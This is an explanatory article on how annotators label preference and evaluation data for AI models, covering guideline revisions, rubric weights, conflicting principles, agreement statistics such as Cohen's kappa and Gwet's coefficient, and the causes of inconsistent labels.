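Some annotators were marking responses wrong over details that the pictures did not make clear. One, for example, questioned whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Others presumably disagreed about vague answers that contained no mistake, such as one that described a picture only as a photo of a person. The researchers rewrote the instructions to ask for "major errors and omissions", and explained what this meant for mistakes in seeing, reasoning and knowledge.

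All three annotators agreed about correctness on 75% of items, up from 61%. When one of three annotators dissents on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so average agreement between two annotators rose from 0.61 + 0.39/3 = 74% to 0.75 + 0.25/3 = 83%. When comparing responses, annotators avoided disagreement 75% of the time, up from 63%.

Some of this gain came from no longer counting small errors, so annotators didn't have to agree on them. That suits a test that needs clear right answers, but a developer who cares about small errors would get more consistent labels that don't reflect those errors. Annotators also have to interpret the word "major". In the medicines pair, they could agree that A contains an error and still disagree over whether it is major.

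### Rubrics and the experts who write them

Asking narrower questions can also reduce disagreement. Ziegler and colleagues suggested having annotators describe a problem with a summary instead of choosing the best summary. Two people might disagree about which problem is worst, but each could accept that the other had found a real one. Rubrics are similar, since their criteria often need only yes-or-no answers.

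Experts usually write these criteria and check one another's work, and by 2026 they often started from an AI draft. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a language model drafted each rubric, experts rewrote it, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), which tests AI systems in medical consultations, a criterion stayed only if at least two of three experts voted to keep it. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, experts wrote criteria that most readers should be able to judge true or false. When independent experts reviewed the finished rubrics, agreement on the validity of the criteria was 93.9%.

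That figure is high, but it measures whether experts accept a criterion, not whether they apply it in the same way. To test how consistently they apply it, people have to use the rubric. *FinProBench* (2026) has two evaluators, who may be people or AI judges, independently score the same piece of financial work, then revises or removes the criteria on which they disagree. Agreement can also be high when people use a rubric. In *iRULER* (2026), two writing tutors scored essays with the same rubric, and their chance-corrected agreement was at least 0.80 on every criterion. But both tutors worked at the same university centre and had used rubrics for years, so they may have learned to read criteria in the same way.

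A sound criterion may also not apply to the response being judged. The experts in *RAR^2* (2026) could mark a criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and they marked between 12.6% and 14.6% of the items as not applicable. Annotators without the "not applicable" option have to choose pass or fail anyway, and they may well disagree on which.

Yes-or-no criteria seem to help AI judges as well. In *RubricsTree* (2026), an automated evaluator of health advice reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.79 with a panel of clinicians when it used small yes-or-no criteria, compared with 0.43 for a baseline that used broad principles. Much of the benefit may come simply from having the same headings. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the scores of AI evaluators that each wrote their own rubric had a correlation of only about 0.24. The correlation rose to about 0.62 as the evaluators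 came to share a structure, and most of the rise came when they began using the same five dimensions. Sharing the full rubric as well had mixed effects. Both results concern AI judges, and people who share headings might still disagree about what belongs under them.

Rubrics still trade criteria off against each other, through their weights. PRBench's experts gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10, with 8 or more for critically important ones. Suppose a rubric for the medicines question gives 8 points for accuracy, 6 for answering the question and 3 for warmth. Response A gets 6 + 3 = 9 and response B gets 8 + 6 = 14, so B wins, as the guideline intends. Now suppose the rubric's author, to be thorough, splits warmth into four criteria, such as sympathy and an offer of further help, each worth 3 points. A gets 6 + 12 = 18 and wins, although nobody has decided that warmth matters more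 than accuracy. For accuracy to be decisive, its weight would have to exceed everything A could gain from warmth. An annotator who only ticks boxes would have no reason to notice the problem. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), a second clinician reviewed each rubric for its criteria, weights and any gaps.

### Where principles conflict or run out

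Buyl and colleagues measured how often a set of principles leaves the choice to the annotator. They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, including "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair of responses, they had the AI model GPT-4o judge which one each principle favoured, if either. There is a consensus if at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. There is a conflict if principles favour different responses. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful than "See a doctor", but it does less to refer the user to an expert. There is indifference if no principle favours either response, so the principles give the annotator no guidance.

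Principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of the pairs in two safety datasets, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference. Buyl and colleagues call a label arbitrary if it goes against a consensus among the principles. They found arbitrary labels in 28.9% of consensus cases in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's early data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a more recent safety dataset, the figure was 14.4% for annotators' general preferences and 20.0% when they judged helpfulness alone.

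"Arbitrary" is a harsh word for these labels, because the annotators were not working from this list of principles and could hardly be unfaithful to it. A consensus may also rest on GPT-4o's reading of a single principle, if the other twenty favour neither response. Two other AI models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, went against the consensus in 9.3% and 15.6% of cases in Anthropic's data. Some of the annotators' departures could therefore be reasonable disagreements with GPT-4o, though annotators departed from the consensus considerably more often than these models did.

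An annotator's priorities show when principles conflict. Suppose truth and warmth favour different responses in 40 pairs, and the annotator sides with truth in 30 of them. Buyl and colleagues would say that truth has a "supremacy" of 30/40 = 0.75 over warmth. They then give every principle a priority score, much as chess ratings summarise many games, so that the gap between two principles' scores predicts how often one will win over the other. As in the Bradley-Terry model, a supremacy of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1.

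In Anthropic's data, annotators gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories and cruelty and low priority to being helpful, which makes sense for labels about harmlessness. No principle took priority in every conflict. Two reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on these labels learned the annotators' priorities fairly well, ordering 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the annotators. But the priorities largely failed to carry over to the language models they then trained with those reward models, which ordered 71% and 44% of the pairs differently.

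This discretion is hard to remove by rewriting the guidelines. Adding principles covers more pairs but creates more conflicts, and narrowing the principles has the opposite effect. Many projects therefore explain how to decide particular cases. For example, the handbook for *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of preferences about conversations with text and images, explains contentious cases. Buyl and colleagues also want datasets to record the reasons for annotators' discretionary decisions.

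### Changing the rules during a project

New cases can also show that the guideline itself is wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 2012 validation images of ImageNet, a standard test for image recognition. They wrongly expected that earlier studies of the dataset's flaws would let them write reliable guidelines in advance, and that trained annotators in constant contact would handle whatever the guidelines missed.

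At first, annotators had to label every visible object. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels across, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The researchers narrowed the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing. Questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun led to further changes.

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies written rules for AI annotators, recommends revising the rules in response to disagreements only if a review of the documents finds a recurring problem in the rules that better wording could fix. If the existing labels treat similar documents differently, it recommends recording the inconsistency and leaving the rule alone, because a revision would make the guideline reproduce old mistakes. It also keeps a separate set of documents for testing and does not use the results to choose revisions.

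Even a justified revision can make existing labels out of date. *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of terms from research on prion diseases, lists several examples. Early in the project, annotators did not label "brain" as an anatomical location or "death" as a complication, but the final guideline requires both. An early label may have followed the guideline when the annotator made it, yet conflict with the final version. If a project mixes labels from both versions, its data contains contradictions that no annotator is responsible for, and removing annotators who disagree will not fix them.

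The InstructGPT team changed its priorities between training and final evaluation, which would have had this effect if the team had mixed the labels. It put helpfulness first during training to avoid difficult decisions, such as when a model should refuse an instruction, and the risk of teaching the model to refuse innocuous ones. The rating questions also changed during the project, so some prompts lack answers to some questions.

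Versioning, which means numbering each edition of the guideline and recording which one each label followed, makes such problems traceable. *RE for AI in Practice*, a 2025 interview study of people working on data for self-driving cars, reports that requirements changed during projects, often without updated documents or training, and that teams sent finished batches back for correction. One participant said, "we couldn't trace which annotation version caused which issue". *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, requires every label to be traceable to a version of the guideline and each major change to have a date and a stated scope.

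Projects can reduce the number of guideline versions by making most changes early. In *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), annotators worked through batches of 10, 30 and 92 medical abstracts and revised the guideline after each batch, then finalised version 1. They labelled eight more abstracts to make sure everyone understood it before moving on to the remaining 360. They still made three important updates after finishing, which became version 2. Annotators who join later need to learn the current version. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual method, in which newcomers label a small set of documents that already have approved answers. If newcomers do badly, the paper favours rewriting the guideline over retraining them.

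Versioning identifies the old labels, but somebody still has to correct them. Volkov and colleagues had annotators use the finished guidelines to recheck images they had already labelled. Rechecking everything is thorough but takes a lot of work. Sometimes a project can recheck only the affected items. After PrionNER's change, for example, a text search for "brain" would find most of the relevant passages. A new trade-off rule for preference labels is harder to apply to old labels, because no search term finds the pairs in which truth and warmth conflict. If annotators had recorded which rule decided each label, the project could use those records to choose which pairs to recheck first.

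Annotators' standards can also shift while the guideline stays the same. Stiennon and colleagues worried that this might happen as annotators gained experience and new ones joined. In most batches, they included comparisons between summaries from one unchanging model and summaries written by people, and found that how often annotators preferred each stayed roughly constant. This is reassuring, but annotators could still have changed how they judged other kinds of pairs, or shifted in opposite directions that cancelled out in the average.

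## Measuring agreement between annotators

Projects often give some items to more than one annotator to compare their labels. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. Two annotators who match on 80 of 100 items have an agreement rate of 80%. If more than two people label each item, researchers usually average the rate over every pair of annotators.

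Some of those matches would happen even if both annotators guessed. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen published a statistic that allows for this, now known as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the rate at which the two annotators would agree if they assigned labels at random, each using every label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

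Kappa's correction for chance agreement makes it easier to compare tasks with different numbers of options. In OpenAI's 2019 project, annotators chose from four summaries and agreed with researchers 38% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.17. With two summaries, the same kappa would require 59% agreement.

### When one label dominates

Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs of responses and agree on 80. Each chooses response A 50 times and response B 50 times. By chance, they would both choose A on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the pairs and both choose B on another 25%, so expected agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

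Now suppose they mark 100 responses as safe or unsafe. They agree on 80 again, but each marks 90 as safe. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. The agreement rate is the same, but the annotators now seem to agree less often than expected by chance.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox and often treat it as a defect. In this example, though, the low kappa reflects a real problem. Each annotator marked 90 responses as safe and flagged ten as unsafe, but they never flagged the same response. If they had, they would have agreed on more than 80 responses. A developer could hardly use these labels to train a model to recognise unsafe responses.

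In 2001, the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different way to calculate expected agreement. For two labels, Gwet's coefficient uses 2q(1 − q), where q is one label's share of all labels given. This value never exceeds 0.50. The annotators comparing pairs still get a coefficient of 0.60. For the safety labels, expected agreement falls to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the coefficient is (0.80 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.76, which is fairly high given that the two annotators never agreed that a response was unsafe.

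The gap can be almost as wide in real data. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the trial randomised individuals or whole communities. One evaluator found no community trials, while the others found four and six. Kappa was 0.04 and Gwet's coefficient was 0.88. (The paper gives observed agreement as 84%, but this appears to be the share of trials on which all three agreed. The average for two evaluators works out at about 89%.)

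Zec and colleagues suggest that Gwet's coefficient might always be appropriate. It describes how often the evaluators agreed overall, but it doesn't show whether they could recognise a community trial, and one of them never identified any. Kappa could not show this either, because its 95% confidence interval ran from −1 to 1. When the rare label matters, it helps to report agreement on that label separately. In the safety example, the two annotators flagged 20 responses between them but never the same one.

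Ratings on a scale have a similar problem when most of them are close together. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), annotators rated AI-written material from 0 to 10. For the coherence of justifications, Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected statistic, was −0.04, although 92% of the paired ratings were within one point of each other. Across all the qualities they rated, alpha averaged 0.16 and Gwet's coefficient 0.76. When nearly every item gets a similar score, even small differences between annotators are about as large as the differences between items, so the ratings are little help in telling which items are better.

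Preference pairs mostly avoid this problem if the project shows the two responses in random order. Each position then wins about half the time, so expected agreement stays near 0.50 and kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus 1. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's training annotators would give a kappa of about 0.45. If a newer model's response always appeared first and won 90% of the time, expected agreement would rise to 0.82 and kappa would fall, even if the annotators chose the same responses.

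### Several annotators, missing labels and scales

Cohen's kappa compares two people. Fleiss' kappa handles larger groups, but every item needs the same number of labels. Preference projects are rarely so tidy, since annotators come and go and some items get five labels while others get two. Krippendorff's alpha copes with this because it uses every item that has at least two labels:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

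Observed disagreement is the average difference between labels for the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. The researcher decides how to measure a difference, so alpha works for unordered labels, ordered scales and numerical scores.

The way a researcher measures the distance between labels can change alpha a great deal. Suppose annotators use all five points of a scale equally often, match on half the items, and differ by one point on the other half. Observed disagreement is 0.5 whether the researcher squares the differences or treats any two different labels as equally far apart. Expected disagreement is 4 with squared differences, so alpha is about 0.88, but it is only 0.8 when all differences count equally, so alpha falls to about 0.38.

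Weighted kappa applies the same idea to two annotators by giving partial credit for near misses. This suits quality ratings, where 4 and 5 are close, but it can mislead for preference strengths. On a scale without a midpoint, "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" are neighbours, so they count as a near match. Yet they become opposite labels when a developer reduces the ratings to A or B for training. A project that trains on A or B therefore needs unweighted kappa as well.

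For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the items and how much comes from the annotators or random error. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) recommends choosing among the several versions of the ICC based on whether the same people score every item, whether those people represent a larger population, whether the project will use one person's score or an average, and whether exact scores matter or only their order.

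To illustrate the last choice, if one annotator scores three responses 7, 5 and 3 and a stricter colleague scores them 6, 4 and 2, the ICC for consistency is 1, because both order and space the responses identically, while the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.89. The one-point gap between the annotators doesn't matter if the scores are only used to decide which response is better, but it does if every response scoring below 5 is discarded. Geijer and colleagues also cite advice to use at least 30 items and three raters.

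The table below adapts a longer comparison by James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language data.

| Statistic | Suitable labels | Annotators | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered | Two | Drops when one label dominates |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered | Three or more | Needs equal numbers of labels per item |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered | Two | Depends on the weights |
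| Krippendorff's alpha | Any | Two or more, with gaps | Depends on how differences count |
| Gwet's coefficient | Unordered or ordered | Two or more, with gaps | Can hide disagreement on a rare label |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Two or more, with gaps | Depends on the version |

### Thresholds and where they came from

The best-known scale for interpreting kappa comes from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. They called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They gave no evidence for these boundaries, which were their personal opinion. For alpha, social scientists commonly rely on data that reaches 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. For the ICC, James notes that psychologists and medical researchers often treat values above 0.75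 as strong.

Different agreement coefficients can lead to different descriptions of the same ratings. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports that two clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, or "moderate", but a Gwet's coefficient of 0.757, or "substantial". Geijer and colleagues warn against using the Landis and Koch descriptions for Gwet's coefficient at all.

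Kappa also depends on the number of available labels. Suppose two annotators each give the correct label 85% of the time, all labels are equally common, and mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong labels. Their kappa would be 0.49 with two labels and 0.69 with ten, because expected agreement falls from 0.50 to 0.10 while observed agreement hardly changes. A project that requires a kappa of 0.60 would therefore accept these annotators only on the ten-label task.

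### The ceiling on close comparisons

Some pairs are so close that careful people will often disagree about them. Suppose each annotator independently picks the favoured response with probability p. Both pick it with probability p², and both pick the other one with probability (1 − p)², so

agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

If two annotators each independently pick the favoured summary with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 0.84, they agree about 73% of the time, which is how often OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about summaries. Each researcher could therefore have picked the favoured summary 84% of the time.

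If the order of responses is random, kappa equals (2p − 1)², which gives the following values.

| Chance of picking the favoured response | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.81 |

Annotators need to pick the favoured response 95% of the time for their agreement to count as "almost perfect". If careful annotators split 70 to 30 on a set of pairs, kappa will be about 0.16, which counts as "slight" agreement. A clearer guideline might settle some of these pairs. But a project could also raise its kappa without improving its annotators, by replacing close pairs with easy ones.

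The formula assumes that every pair is equally hard. Agreement would also be 73% if 46% of the pairs were obvious to everyone and the annotators guessed at random on the other 54%, since 0.46 + 0.54 / 2 = 0.73. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish these situations, so the people running a project have to look at which pairs their annotators disagree on.

Some pairs seem harder to label than others. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammatical error correction, four people labelled 50 pairs on which three AI judges had agreed and 50 on which the judges had split two to one. The people agreed with one another more often on the first group. Where they reached a consensus, it matched the AI judges' label for 77.4% of the first group and 57.9% of the second.

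### Scoring responses singly or in pairs

Developers usually collect comparisons, partly because many researchers believe people compare responses more reliably than they score them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this belief in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a paper for the CoMeDi workshop. They had 33 graduate students use two formats to label 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's early data, half concerning helpfulness and half harmlessness.

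In one format, students scored each response on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose A, B or neither, and recorded how much better their choice was. Each student labelled the same items in both formats, at different times and in a different order, and two students labelled each item. To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev assumed that a student preferred the response they had scored higher.

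| Agreement between two students | Scored singly | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa for scores or strengths | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one had none | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa for preferences | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Neither format had a clear advantage. However, the instructions left "quality" undefined to encourage different interpretations, so this was opinion-based labelling. A strict guideline might work better in one format than the other, but we cannot tell which from this experiment.

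A student's preferences in the two formats matched only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when comparing pairs. Few of the items that caused strong disagreement among students in one format also did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that the two formats may measure different things. That is plausible, but some students might also have changed their answers when repeating the same format, which the experiment did not test.

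An earlier Google study, *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), found a larger difference between two labelling set-ups. Six trained annotators picked the best of five summaries. Their average kappa was 0.59 in an interface they had used for six months. It fell to 0.46 in a new interface that asked them to rank as many of the best summaries as they liked, then recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. The interface and the task changed together, so either could have caused the drop, as could lack of practice.

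### Agreement in recent datasets

Recent agreement figures vary widely, mostly because the tasks differ. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional work, people checked whether responses met factual criteria, such as a correct calculation or a required field. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had experts from various industries compare work from their own fields. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had 16 experts compare long AI-written research reports. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive.

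| Dataset | Judgement | Agreement rate | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Pass or fail on a factual criterion | 99.8% | 0.996 |
| Lv and colleagues | Better research report | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| *GDPval* | Better piece of work | 71% | not given |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | More persuasive argument | 56% | 0.12 |

Expertise and time did not remove the disagreement. Experts in *GDPval* spent an average of 109 minutes assessing a piece of work, yet agreed about as often as OpenAI's researchers had on short summaries. Lv and colleagues deliberately made their task hard by keeping only the two best reports for each question, because a model learns less from a pair in which one report is obviously worse. Their 71.4% agreement rate therefore depends as much on the pairs as on the experts.

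Agreement also varies within a dataset. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared each annotator's choice with the most common choice of three others. These choices matched 74.3% of the time on questions about numerical data but only 59.5% on open questions. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated the emotional support given by AI models. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for how well a response soothed the user and 0.40 for a criterion called "Endorse". The 0.40 came from 60 items and had a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so the true value could be anywhere from slight to substantial on the Landis and Koch scale.

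Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report the highest figure for preferences, a weighted kappa of 0.89 for 40,476 comparisons in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Kappa was 0.90 for programming tasks and 0.86 for languages other than English. Each comparison had three to five labels, on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Before calculating kappa, the researchers kept only the three labels that agreed most for each comparison and removed comparisons on which even these three differed widely.

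This kind of selection raises agreement regardless of how good the labels are. If five annotators each toss a coin to choose A or B, at least three will always match, so keeping the three most similar labels would turn guesses into complete agreement. The effect is weaker on NVIDIA's six-point scale and does not apply to comparisons with only three labels. But Wang and colleagues attribute their high figure partly to this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72 when they removed the 13% of pairs with the strongest disagreement. The remaining labels may be more useful for training, but the higher figure does not measure how consistently people labelled the original items.

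Human agreement is also a poor guide to the best score a model could achieve. Lv and colleagues call their 71.4% agreement rate a practical upper bound, but their final labels are majority votes, which are more stable than one person's choice. If all the pairs were equally hard, a model that always picked the report experts were more likely to prefer would match the majority of three experts about 92% of the time. If every pair were either obvious or split experts evenly, the figure would be only about 71%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, an AI judge matched the majority 72% of the time, although two people matched each other only 56% of the time. *What Users Cannot See* makes a similar point about averaged ratings and cautions that such a result does not show that the AI judge is better than the people.

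### Agreeing on the wrong label

All these statistics compare annotators with one another rather than with the guideline. James points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement, while low agreement may reflect real ambiguity. The ceiling formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so we would expect 73% agreement whether annotators follow the guideline 84% of the time or 16% of the time.

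Suppose ten annotators label 100 pairs like the medicines pair, and all of them choose the wrong response in every pair because they have forgotten the rule about high-stakes questions. Kappa, alpha and Gwet's coefficient are all 1, because they correct only for chance agreement and a shared misreading is not chance. If one annotator then rereads the guideline and starts choosing the correct response, that person's agreement with the other nine falls to zero, and the group's average agreement rate drops to 80%.

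## Why the same content gets different labels

Suppose an annotator chooses the curt, correct answer to the medicines question on Monday and the warm answer with the error on Thursday. They may have skimmed the answers on Thursday, or found the choice close both times. They may have no settled view of what makes such an answer good, or they may now read the guideline differently. They may also have labelled Thursday's pair at the end of a long shift. An agreement statistic doesn't distinguish these causes, but they need different remedies. Someone who isn't reading the responses won't benefit from a clearer guideline, nor will a warning about carelessness help someone who reads carefully and still can't decide.

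| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Mistakes on obvious items, very fast answers | Allow more time; retrain or remove the annotator |
| Close call | Labels change mostly on pairs the annotator called close | Allow ties, collect more labels, or add a rule that decides such pairs |
| No settled view | A careful annotator's labels change when items come back, especially with new wording | Offer "unsure", ask narrower questions, or drop the item |
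| Different readings of a criterion | Each annotator's labels are stable, but in interviews they explain the criterion differently | Define the criterion and give examples |
| Changing conditions | Labels drift during a shift, or change when the two responses swap places | Randomise the order, shorten shifts |

Almost any of these causes could explain a changed label on a repeated item, so projects need to combine tests. Suppose annotators change 30% of their labels on identical items and 35% on reworded ones. The rewording then accounts for only about 5 percentage points, and something else must explain the other 30.

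The reworded question must also keep the same meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues treat "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent. But changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a criterion, so an annotator could answer yes to the first version and no to the second without being inconsistent.

### Close calls

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat test. Participants supplied questions they had recently asked ChatGPT, along with facts about themselves. They compared two responses to each question, only one of which drew on those facts. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

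When labellers repeated 75 comparisons, they preferred the same response as before in 51 (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first called that response much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it only slightly better.

We would expect this pattern if close calls caused many of the changes. Leaving ties aside, the ceiling formula for two independent choices implies that people with a strong preference pick the response they favour about 85% of the time, and people with a slight preference about 71%. But the gap between 73.9% and 58.6% may be due to chance, since its margin of error is roughly 22 points, even before accounting for the same ten people having made all the choices. Close calls also can't easily explain why people reversed or dropped a quarter of their strong preferences.

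The participants were giving their own preferences without a guideline, so a changed choice was not a mistake, though it might be in a rule-based project. An annotator who likes warmth may find the medicines pair close, but the trade-off rule decides it, so the remedy is to remind the annotator of the rule. If the guideline doesn't decide a pair, more labels will show how evenly people split. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead kept only the strong preferences, 291 of 673, for its main experiments, which gives cleaner labels but discards most of the difficult comparisons.

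### Similar items in two large datasets

People may also answer without having a view. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, which is why "90% survival" and "10% mortality" can lead to different choices. In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that both problems affect the labels developers use to train assistants.

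They looked for evidence in two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. For *PluriHarms*, 100 people each rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer each of 150 prompts. Both datasets consist of opinions, so neither had a guideline that fixed the right score.

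To find similar items, Ghafouri and colleagues used a model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and lower for less similar ones. They counted an annotator as inconsistent if their scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the score differences in each dataset.

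| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The 19.9% figure for PRISM is hard to interpret, partly because it depends heavily on which pairs Ghafouri and colleagues included. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, they counted 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the 19.9% figure, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses. In the rest, the annotator scored two different responses, so the different scores may reflect a difference in quality rather than inconsistency.

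The 35.7% figure for *PluriHarms* has a similar problem. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of these pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other. In one pair, for instance, one prompt described cruelty to a cat in general terms and the other described it in graphic detail. Annotators rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 106 observations. The 35.7% includes these as inconsistencies, but they were counted as correct in the closer analysis, which found 78 strong inconsistencies, or 11.6%.

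Embeddings cause this problem because they capture what a text is about better than which label it should get. "Can I take ibuprofen with paracetamol?" and "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" are very similar sentences, but only the second describes a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. *PluriHarms* uses prompts generated in sets that keep the topic constant while varying the harm. Similarity scores are good for finding candidate pairs, but someone still has to check whether the guideline would treat both texts alike.

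A 15-point change in scores also does not necessarily change a preference label. If an annotator scores two responses 85 and 60 one day and 70 and 45 the next, both scores have fallen by 15 points, but the annotator still prefers the first response.

### Forty-four identical items

The cleanest evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator gave different scores to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and assigned a likely cause.

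| Classification | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (56.8%) | 36.5 | A greeting in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (31.8%) | 33.1 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9.1%) | 31.0 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2.3%) | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

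People are unlikely to have strong and changing views about "Hi there! How can I help you today?", so the scores of 10, 50 and 100 probably don't reflect a preference. The answer about Kanye West could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another. The echoed prompt was an obvious failure, so the annotator who scored it 47 probably hadn't read it properly.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They take this as support for their categories, but the pattern results partly from their method, because they classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that nobody can observe an annotator's thoughts directly.

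Some of these annotators may not have changed their minds over time. After the opening turn of a conversation, participants in Kirk and colleagues' PRISM study saw two responses from the same model together. In at least some cases, the model probably wrote the same reply twice, and the participant scored identical texts side by side. One reply that received scores of both 100 and 50 acknowledged the user's thanks and mentioned earlier tips on investing, an exchange unlikely to occur twice. A participant who thought that one response had to win might have scored two identical replies differently. Four of the nine published examples also include a score of exactly 50, which could mean that people left the slider in the middle.

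The greeting's three scores must have come from more than one screen, so they are better evidence of instability. They also form three pairs, so this one annotator may account for three of the 44 cases. Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases with a gap of at least 15 points, so the 44 cases cannot be used to estimate how often people score identical items consistently.

For trivial exchanges, they recommend leaving the item out or asking only whether the response is acceptable. For responses with both strengths and weaknesses, they suggest asking separate questions about qualities such as accuracy and clarity, or giving explicit instructions on which matters more. A rule-based project would usually need those instructions even if it asked separate questions, because separate ratings don't determine which quality takes priority when accuracy and warmth conflict.

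### Reworded items

Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the seven prompt pairs in *PluriHarms* made the same request in different words. Annotators scored the two versions within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of observations, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety limits and 0 to a reworded version.

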